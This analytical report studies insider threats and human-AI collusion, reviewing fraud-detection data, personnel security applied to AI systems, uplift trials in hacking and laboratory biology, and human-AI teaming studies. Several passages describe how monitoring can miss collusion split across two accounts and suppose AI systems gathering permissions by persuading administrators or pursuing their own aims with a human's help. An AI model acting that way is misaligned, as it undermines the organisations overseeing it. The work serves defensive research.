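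In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think the remaining thefts were probably inside jobs too, because nobody noticed the material disappearing. They add that insiders commit a large share of thefts from other kinds of heavily guarded sites. This is good evidence that insiders are the main route to theft where there are guards and fences. It does not show how often insiders collude, because a lone technician and a ring of five both count as insiders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2014), which published the guide, describes its ten case studies as examples of what institutions should not do, so they can show how protection fails but not how often.

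### How colluding insiders come to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds.

Collusion does not seem to stop people from reporting fraud. In ACFE's 2016 report, tips exposed 37% of frauds by a lone insider and between 42% and 44% of frauds with accomplices. Routine controls such as management review caught a slightly larger share of lone offenders than of groups. ACFE had expected larger differences. A plausible reason tips remain common is that a group can corrupt the check it needs to pass but cannot corrupt everybody who might notice, and each new member may also talk.

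Audits played a larger part in CERT's cases. Among the frauds whose files recorded a method of detection, audits exposed 41%, non-technical means such as customers' complaints and colleagues' suspicions exposed 39%, and fraud-detection software exposed only 6%. The people who detected the frauds were most often employees, none of whom worked in IT. Nearly half of the files had no information on detection, so these percentages are based on few cases.

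Neither set of figures measures how likely a colleague who sees something is to report it, which is the probability that mattered in the earlier arithmetic about recruiting accomplices. An older CERT study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, which Cummings and colleagues summarise, comes a little closer. In 85% of those incidents, somebody besides the insider, who may have been an accomplice, a friend or a worried colleague, knew about the scheme before or while it happened. Knowledge did not always lead to a report in time, but the figure overstates people's reluctance to report, because a scheme that a colleague stopped at the planning stage would not be among the 23 incidents.

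A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. At one bank in the 2012 study, a temporary employee stole 12 customers' cash deposits over three months. Each customer complained that the money had not reached their account, but the bank began to investigate only after the twelfth complaint.

ACFE recommends training staff to recognise fraud and says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, but the published figures support a much smaller effect. Of the employees who gave tips, 71% worked for organisations that provided training and 29% for organisations that did not. But 67% of all the organisations in the survey provided training, so about two-thirds of the tips would come from such organisations even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to give a tip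 (71/67 divided by 29/33).

In the survey, organisations that made staff rotate jobs or take holidays had a median loss of $65,000 and caught frauds in 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for those that did not. These controls plausibly help because a replacement sees the books without having agreed to hide anything. But an organisation with one good control often has several, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

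### The cases that nobody recorded

Every figure so far describes insiders who were caught. According to CERT, victims often decide against prosecution because the sums are small, the case would be hard to prove or the publicity would hurt them, so its sample may lean towards serious frauds with good evidence. ACFE asked each examiner for their largest case, so its sample also leans towards serious frauds. Since groups tend to steal more than individuals, the ACFE sample probably overstates how common groups are.

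In ACFE's data, 49% of frauds involved more than one person, but it is hard to know whether this overstates or understates the true share. The survey is compatible with a true share of about 66%, if collusion halves the chance that a fraud comes to light, or about 32%, if collusion doubles that chance because groups leak.

The equal durations are not decisive either. An undiscovered fraud has no recorded length, so collusion could help many schemes escape detection for good even if those that are caught last about 12 months. Martin and Mercer argue more broadly that organisations tend to mistake an absence of evidence for proof that they have no insiders.

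The records also contain little information about AI. CERT's cases ended more than a decade before firms had AI systems that could do office work. ACFE's cases are recent enough that some fraudsters may have used chatbots, but the survey counts only people. An employee who planned a fraud with a chatbot's help would presumably be counted as a lone offender, so that row of the table may already include a few human-AI teams.

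### Personnel security for AI systems

Personnel security aims to ensure that people with access deserve it and continue to do so. Martin and Mercer argue that much of it could apply to AI systems. They divide its measures into those used before an organisation trusts someone, those used afterwards, and the foundations that support both, such as leadership and culture. The approach is attractive because organisations already have personnel security departments and procedures. Its weakness, which Martin and Mercer admit, is that many of the practices have little evidence behind them even for people.

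#### Before access

An employer checks a job applicant's identity, qualifications and criminal record, and may look for debts or troubling associates. Martin and Mercer propose vetting an AI system by testing it before deployment, reviewing its training data, and reading its model card, the developer's description of what the model is for and how well it performs, which they compare to a CV. A model has no criminal record, but they suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a register of AI systems' past wrongdoing.

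Background checks catch few fraudsters. Employers had run them on 64% of the offenders in ACFE's survey, and 88% of those checks found nothing of concern. Most offenders had no record to find. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turn against their employer only after joining.

Checks before access may be more useful for models than for people, because much of what could go wrong with a model is already present when training ends. A tester can also put a model through the same situation thousands of times, which a job applicant would not tolerate. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a tester who does 3,000 independent runs has a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Martin and Mercer think a tester with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day.

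But repeating tests helps only if they include the situation that matters. A model that misbehaves only at one particular person's request will pass any number of tests in which that person never appears, much as the narrow secret loyalties described earlier escaped their auditors. Likewise, a model that behaves perfectly when tested alone may still collude with a dishonest employee. Test results also go out of date when a model is changed or replaced under the same name, a problem employers don't usually have with human staff. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less closely than the original system, and that well-meaning developers can gradually change a system's behaviour by editing its instructions.

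#### After access

Once a person or a system has access, the organisation can limit what they reach, record what they do, investigate anything odd and punish wrongdoing. Of these controls, limits on access transfer most directly to AI systems. Employees tend to collect permissions as they change jobs, and Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to collect them too, for instance by persuading an administrator that a task requires them. When a person and an AI system work together, the organisation has to consider their combined permissions. If an assistant can add a supplier to the accounts and its user can approve payments to that supplier, together they can do what the rules forbid either to do alone.

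Logging ought to make a model easier to supervise than a person. An organisation can record every instruction an assistant receives and every action it takes, but it cannot record what two employees say in private. The fraud cases suggest some caution about how much this helps, because logs were better at showing who had done something once somebody suspected it than at raising the suspicion. In the older CERT study, logs helped to identify the insider in 74% of incidents, but in the later one software rarely raised the alarm.

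Martin and Mercer suggest that AI could read the logs that nobody has time to read. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on a task of this kind. The models looked for threats in 51 days of records from a simulated company, where only 106 of 2,904 records came from the three employees who posed a risk. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the telephone, and the login that followed appeared under the employee's name. A monitor that examined one person at a time could not detect this, because the evidence was in two people's records. Some models found the attack but blamed the victim.

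Flynt gave each of the three employees a separate set of behaviours, so the benchmark does not test collusion, but it would be similarly hard to detect. When a person and an AI assistant work together, their actions fall under two separate accounts, and each account may look ordinary unless somebody compares the two.

Reporting by colleagues is the safeguard that carries over worst from human collusion to collusion with AI systems. People are partly given away by their lives outside the task. In ACFE's survey, 39% of offenders were living beyond their means and 29% had money troubles, though the survey did not measure how many honest employees fit the same descriptions. A model has no personal spending to notice, and nobody sits beside it for years and sees that it has changed. Investigators also noted unusual closeness between the offender and a supplier or customer in 29% of corruption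 cases, against 17% of all cases. Closeness to an AI assistant is less likely to raise suspicion, because an employee who spends all day with one just looks hard-working.

Martin and Mercer propose that models from different vendors check one another's output, as a substitute for watchful colleagues. Using different vendors is sensible because copies of one model are likely to share a flaw. But a checking model sees only what its operator sends it, while a colleague may overhear a remark or wonder why someone never takes a holiday. The person in a mixed team still has human colleagues, and they may be the organisation's best chance of a tip. If AI systems replace most of the staff around a dishonest manager, the organisation loses the kind of people whose tips exposed about a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's survey.

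Punishment has the same limitation. Employers dismissed 68% of the offenders in that survey and referred 54% of cases to the police, and the prospect of such punishment presumably discourages others. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent sanction for an AI system. Switching a system off stops it from doing further harm, but the threat of losing a career doesn't apply to a model. They would aim deterrence at the people who might try to recruit or manipulate an AI system. For a human-AI team, that means persuading the human partner that they will be caught through the logs.

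Martin and Mercer include exit procedures for people but not for AI systems, and think it less plausible that a model could do harm after its removal. In a team of people and AI systems, a person's departure may be harder to handle than a model's, because an employer who closes a dishonest employee's account on their last day may leave an assistant still carrying out the employee's instructions.

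#### Foundations

Governance, leadership, culture and incident planning transfer fairly easily from human insiders to AI, because they concern the organisation and not the nature of the insider. Organisations are also most lenient with powerful people in these areas. Employers in ACFE's survey dismissed 75% of offenders who were ordinary employees but only 52% of those who were owners or executives. They gave no internal punishment to 12% of the owners and executives, compared with 2% of the employees. An executive who directs a firm's AI systems may therefore have the most capable accomplice and the least reason to fear punishment.

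Small organisations, by contrast, often lack checks against fraud. Only 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline for reporting it, compared with 85% of larger ones, and a firm of five people can hardly divide responsibility for its accounts among four of them. An AI system could provide the missing second approval, which would be better than no check, provided that the owner cannot simply instruct it to approve.

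Organisations also tend to underrate the danger from their own people, which Bunn and Sagan, in *Insider Threats*, attribute to individual and institutional biases. AI adds a gap between departments. In a typical firm, the personnel department would hear that a clerk has money troubles, the IT department would hold the log of what the clerk asked an AI assistant to do, and neither would have much reason to call the other. Martin and Mercer observe that personnel security specialists mostly do not think about AI, nor AI specialists about insiders, and they would like a single field of "insider security" to cover both. Official definitions that describe an insider as a person make it easier to leave AI systems out.

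## Randomised trials of people given AI help with dangerous tasks

An uplift trial tests whether an AI model helps people complete a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them the model, set everyone the same task and compare how many in each group succeed. Fraud records cannot show whether an AI system made a difference, because nobody knows how a clerk who used one would have fared without it. The main published trials on dangerous tasks concern hacking and biology.

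### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model. If volunteers chose for themselves, the AI group might attract more people who were already good with computers, and the researchers would mistake their skill for an effect of the model. The other participants form a control group, which usually keeps ordinary internet search. In most of these trials, uplift therefore means the gain over what a person can find online, which is probably smaller than the gain over having no help.

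The researchers should also choose one primary outcome before they see any results, such as finishing the whole task in the time allowed. A long trial offers dozens of possible comparisons, and some will seem to show that AI helped just by chance. With 20 independent comparisons, each with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Careful teams publicly register their primary outcome in advance and hide from the markers which participants had AI.

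No ethics board would let volunteers build a weapon or rob a bank, so researchers either set a safer task that needs similar skills or ask for a written plan, which experts then grade. The safer task tests what people can do in practice, but the results may not carry over to the dangerous one. A written plan can cover the whole dangerous project, but the person who wrote it may be unable to carry it out.

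### Hacking with and without a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted computer-security challenges. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the rest had none. The main test was whether participants could complete any of three attack chains, each a simulated attack from start to finish.

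In most cases, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost no one finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more.

AI helped novices mainly on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the models gave people some mixture of basic skill and motivation to keep going. They advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. These speeds are also hard to interpret because AI may let slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, which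 would lengthen the AI group's average time.

Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals slowed people down, so RAND was measuring the models together with their safeguards. That is the right measurement for a member of the public using a commercial product, but it is less informative about someone who can use a version without safeguards, as a few employees of an AI developer might.

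### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of recreating a virus. Seventy-seven could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

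An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. Two couriers collected everyone's samples and shuffled them before marking, so the markers could not tell which group a sample came from. The team had preregistered completion of all three core tasks as its primary outcome. Only nine people completed all three, four with AI and five without.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
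|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, counting only people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows no sign that AI helped. The result in the second row falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the result in the third meets it. Excluding people with poor attendance can bias a randomised comparison, because the two groups may lose different kinds of people, but here the numbers excluded were almost equal (13 with AI and 12 without). On this task the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

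Hong and colleagues also found signs that AI helped people make progress short of completing a task. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

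Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model an image, and on the easiest core task heavy users did no better than light users. On one of the harder tasks the models often gave wrong answers, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors.

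### Smaller trials and written plans

An earlier laboratory study had seemed to show a larger benefit from AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work to carry out a common laboratory procedure. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

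After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. The paper's figures for the control group are inconsistent and imply either two or three. Experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which makes it harder to say what the AI contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and argue that such trials should stop aiming for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to observe closely where the help succeeds or fails. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, a problem that completion rates would not have revealed.

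Anthropic's best-known uplift figure comes from a 2025 trial of written plans, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and reviewers from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Every participant made critical errors. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as 2.53-fold uplift. The uplift was 1.70-fold for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.

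Anthropic had set two thresholds before judging the result. Uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of fivefold or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out danger and applied stricter protections as a precaution. The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given only fourfold uplift. Had the control group scored 10%, the same 63% would have counted as more than sixfold uplift. The ratio depends on the control group's score as well as the model's help, so readers need both groups' scores.

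In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven AI developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this sort. Other developers have since reported them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that covered plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned with a model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The trial included the third group because helping someone create a plan differs from helping someone improve one. Under criteria fixed in advance, the trial confirmed a material gain only in the radiological domain.

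The revision test is more relevant to an employee who already has a rough idea of what to do. But nobody in the trial revised a plan without AI, so we cannot tell whether some of the improvement on the second day came from a night's sleep and another look rather than from the model's help.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices who used the company's new model, Beam, with a control group who used an existing model, Kimi K3. This is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk. But Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, citing the small sample and one extreme result. Both are reasons to be unsure whether there was uplift. The trial also had no group without AI, so the comparison cannot show whether the two models were useless or equally helpful.

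### Why a null result need not mean safety

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had much less power to detect an effect than planned. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% range for the primary outcome runs from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

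When successes are rare, these trials can miss small differences that would matter a great deal outside them. If 1,000 people attempt something terrible, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 7% means 20 more disasters. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that rise. The RAND trial had a similar difficulty with its harder chains. When almost everybody fails, a model may have brought people much closer to success without changing the number who succeed.

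RAND and Hong and colleagues also tested old models, from 2025, mostly as chatbots that advise while the person does the work. By June 2026, AI agents had solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models and helped to run the laboratory trial, says that four new frontier models appeared while that trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

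METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper automated tests that developers can run on every model. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Outside reviewers, in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to do more testing with people.

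The null results are still informative. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the laboratory trial's outcome. The median prediction was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists, who presumably knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems about the right adjustment. The trial gave good reason to doubt that chatbots of mid-2025 were giving beginners the skills of virologists, but little reason to be less concerned about later models.

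### Physical skill as a barrier

Laboratory work is hard, and reading about it may not make anyone good at it. This could explain the laboratory trial's result better than sample size does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, supports this by contrasting the trial with a study of biology tasks done at a computer, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Much of what an experienced worker knows is tacit, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean, and a video may teach it better than text. Real attackers would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

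Other results suggest a lower barrier. More than half of the control group in the laboratory trial completed the easiest core task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people that found no uplift. All the participants, including those without AI, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work.

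The UK AI Security Institute is more alarmed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The second finding does not show that more novices succeed with AI than with the internet alone, which is what Hong and colleagues were trying to measure.

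A lack of physical skill probably did limit how much chatbots could help beginners in 2025. But this limit offers no protection against tasks done entirely on a computer, such as hacking or accounting fraud, and little against insiders who already have the skill. An experienced laboratory technician may lack only the knowledge of what to do and in what order, which an AI model can supply far more easily than physical skill.

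### Novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, partly because novices are easier to find than experts and more alike, so random assignment is more likely to produce two similar groups. METR also points out that success at original research, which a trial of experts might test, is harder to define than success at an established procedure. One way to handle the differences between experts is to have each of them do one task with AI and a matched task without it, with half of the experts using AI first, so that they serve as their own controls.

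Novices are also worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 novices for every expert, and both are equally likely to want to do harm. Novices will then carry out more successful attacks than experts if their success rate is more than a thousandth of the experts' rate. A small increase in novices' success rate could therefore do more damage than a large increase in experts' success rate.

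However, experts may well benefit from AI before novices do, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. If so, a regulator who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will recognise the danger late. Experts have also caused harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who had both the knowledge and the access, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But such a person may not need AI, and a model cannot add much to a success rate that is already high.

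There is less evidence on people with training, and most of it comes from written work. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 mistakes that would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol.

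Comparisons across these trials need care. People who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal mistakes, while an earlier group who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but the earlier group could spread it over four days and the later group over three. This difference in scheduling may have outweighed the improvement in the model.

In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI, had to devise a defence for crops against an engineered disease. The two teams with experts in plant disease scored only slightly higher than those with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. No team worked without AI, so the exercise did not measure how much AI helped. In Anthropic's related tests on weapons, users who knew how to challenge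 the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

The people who gain most may therefore be between the two extremes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Many insiders plausibly fit this description, because they know one part of an organisation very well and the rest hardly at all. Resources probably matter too. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. However, it said its overall judgement of the model's biological and chemical risk was much less clear than for earlier models.

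### Trials without insiders or guards

These trials leave two large gaps for the study of mixed teams, because their participants had no insider access and nobody was trying to catch them.

The laboratory trials gave participants a room full of equipment, as an insider might have, but no colleagues who trusted them, no knowledge of how a particular organisation runs its checks, and no authority to sign for anything. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask other people for help. This was sensible in a study of what AI adds, but it excludes much of what makes an insider dangerous, such as the purchasing officer's ability, in the earlier example, to ask the finance department an innocent-sounding question and get an honest answer.

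It may matter more that nobody in either trial was looking for wrongdoing, though observers watched the Los Alamos volunteers for safety and the organisers of the larger trial kept every conversation with the models. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in hacking tests and recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond. A person evading oversight has to complete the task and avoid notice, and AI may affect these differently.

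Suppose a clerk has a 10% chance of completing a theft, with or without AI, and a clerk who completes it alone has a 60% chance of getting caught. If a model's help with the paperwork cuts that to 20%, the chance of an undetected theft doubles from 4% to 8%, but a trial that counted only completed thefts would show no uplift. Such a trial could also overstate the added danger. If AI doubles the chance of completion from 10% to 20%, but the record of the clerk's conversations with it raises the chance of getting caught from 20% to 60%, the trial would show a twofold uplift even though the chance of an undetected theft stays at 8%.

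Gupta and colleagues came closest to covering this. Besides technical experts, they had specialists in security operations read each plan and estimate how likely the authorities were to stop it at each stage. These estimates are better than nothing, but guesses based on a written plan are a poor substitute for testing whether real guards would notice something.

Participants also faced no risk of punishment. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. A real plotter may be far more determined than a paid volunteer, or may give up at the first sign of suspicion for fear of prison. In every trial, the harmful aim, real or pretended, belonged to the person, and the model's role was to answer questions. None tested a model that had its own aim and needed a person's help.

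## Studies comparing people, models and the two together

The trials of AI help with dangerous tasks rarely had the model attempt the task alone, so they could not show whether the person added anything. This matters to an organisation worried about mixed teams, because it may already have tested its defences against a dishonest employee and against a misbehaving model. Those results are a rough guide to the threat from a team if the two together do no better than the stronger of them, but they understate the threat if the team does better.

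### Two comparisons

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) review such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and distinguish two ways of scoring a human–AI pair. "Human augmentation" compares the pair with the person alone, as an uplift trial does. "Human–AI synergy" compares the pair with the person or the model alone, whichever scores higher.

Suppose an employee can solve 30 of 100 problems alone, a model can solve 60 alone, and the employee using the model can solve 50. The employee solves 20 more problems with the model than without it, but the two together solve 10 fewer than the model does alone.

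Both patterns occur in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
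| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the model and when to overrule it, while people who are bad at the task overrule it at the wrong times.

A team scoring below its stronger member gives a defender little reassurance. A plotter who knows that the model is better can leave the work to it, so the stronger member's score is closer to the minimum for a sensible team than to the maximum.

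### The average over hundreds of experiments

The 2024 review covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To average scores as different as accuracy and writing quality, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference in performance into Hedges' *g*, which expresses it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of unaided people. Pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

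The pair beat both the person and the model working alone, by 0.46, when the person was the better of the two, but fell short of the model by 0.54 when the model was better. Pairs also did worse on decisions between fixed options than on creative work such as writing, where they had a small advantage that could be due to chance.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI for which AI agents found and read the studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better member alone by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but the two reviews found effects in the same direction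 from almost entirely different experiments.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results (about 9%) included a score for the model alone. The rest can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. Comparing a pair with the better of its two members also sets the baseline slightly too high, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. This matters most when the person and the model are about equally good.

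The experiments may also have understated how well people can perform. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Where participants had both explanations from the AI and feedback on their answers, pairs tended to beat their better member, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than their better member, by 0.31. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

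An employee who has used the same assistant every day for a year has had far more practice than these participants. But practice at ordinary work may not teach employees how to get a fraud past an auditor, because they may get no clear feedback on their attempts until they are fired.

The way the pairs worked is a bigger mismatch with the threat. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 update found better results on both comparisons where people and AI divided the work, although this analysis was exploratory and the studies differed in other ways. The purchasing officer described earlier divides the work with a model, which reads four years of tenders before she uses her own authority to award the contract, whereas the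 averages come mainly from people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice.

### Novices with biology questions

The same pattern appears in work closer to the dangers that AI developers test for. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight task sets to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, participants could consult several leading models of 2025 and compare their answers, while without it they had only the internet.

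In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that experts tried, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

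The models usually did better without the novices. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25% and models alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, which covers practical knowledge for research, the scores were 42% and 61%. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty, so refusals are unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the novices could not recognise a right answer when they had one. Most tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

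The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended problems. But the team stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that the people added skill.

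On a long virology task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given participants the main scientific paper on the subject, which probably removed much of the need for AI. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret. Still, it suggests a limit on how much AI would help an insider who already has the right documents.

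### Agents that work alone

Almost nobody in RAND's trial finished the harder simulated cyberattacks, even with eight hours and a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write programs and run commands on its own. With models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of computer security, and a person stepped in only occasionally, to deal with frozen processes.

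The retest used different models and removed the human attacker, and one model saved time by building on another model's earlier progress. Nobody repeated the trial with people directing the 2026 agents, so there is no score for the pair. But the agents had solved every challenge, so a human partner could not have raised their success rate and could at most have saved some time or money.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison, because people and agents faced the same new challenges with the same models. The paper covers a 24-hour contest held by IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia. In this "capture the flag" event, teams found and exploited weaknesses in practice systems to recover hidden pieces of text. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and could use an assistant built on Anthropic's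 Claude models. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude model on the same 17 challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and took about four hours of running time and less than $100.

The conversation logs help explain why so many people with the same models did worse. Before the contest, most contestants said they would work by trial and error with the assistant, but during it their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. They were mainly passing commands and output between the model and the computer, which an agent can do itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor instructions and missing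 context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did.

Two agents designed specifically for such contests did much worse than general assistants using the same strong models, partly because they had a fixed set of tools. A poor score for a model working alone may therefore reflect the software around it, in which case a tester who relies on that score will overestimate how much a human partner adds.

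### Where people still add skill

The same contest also produced evidence that a person and an agent can do better together. The developers of the winning agent retried the five challenges it had failed, this time giving it occasional guidance. Together they solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. In one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen it did not have. The person guiding it told it to study the code instead, supplied a file it had been unable to download, and later prompted it to look at more of the program.

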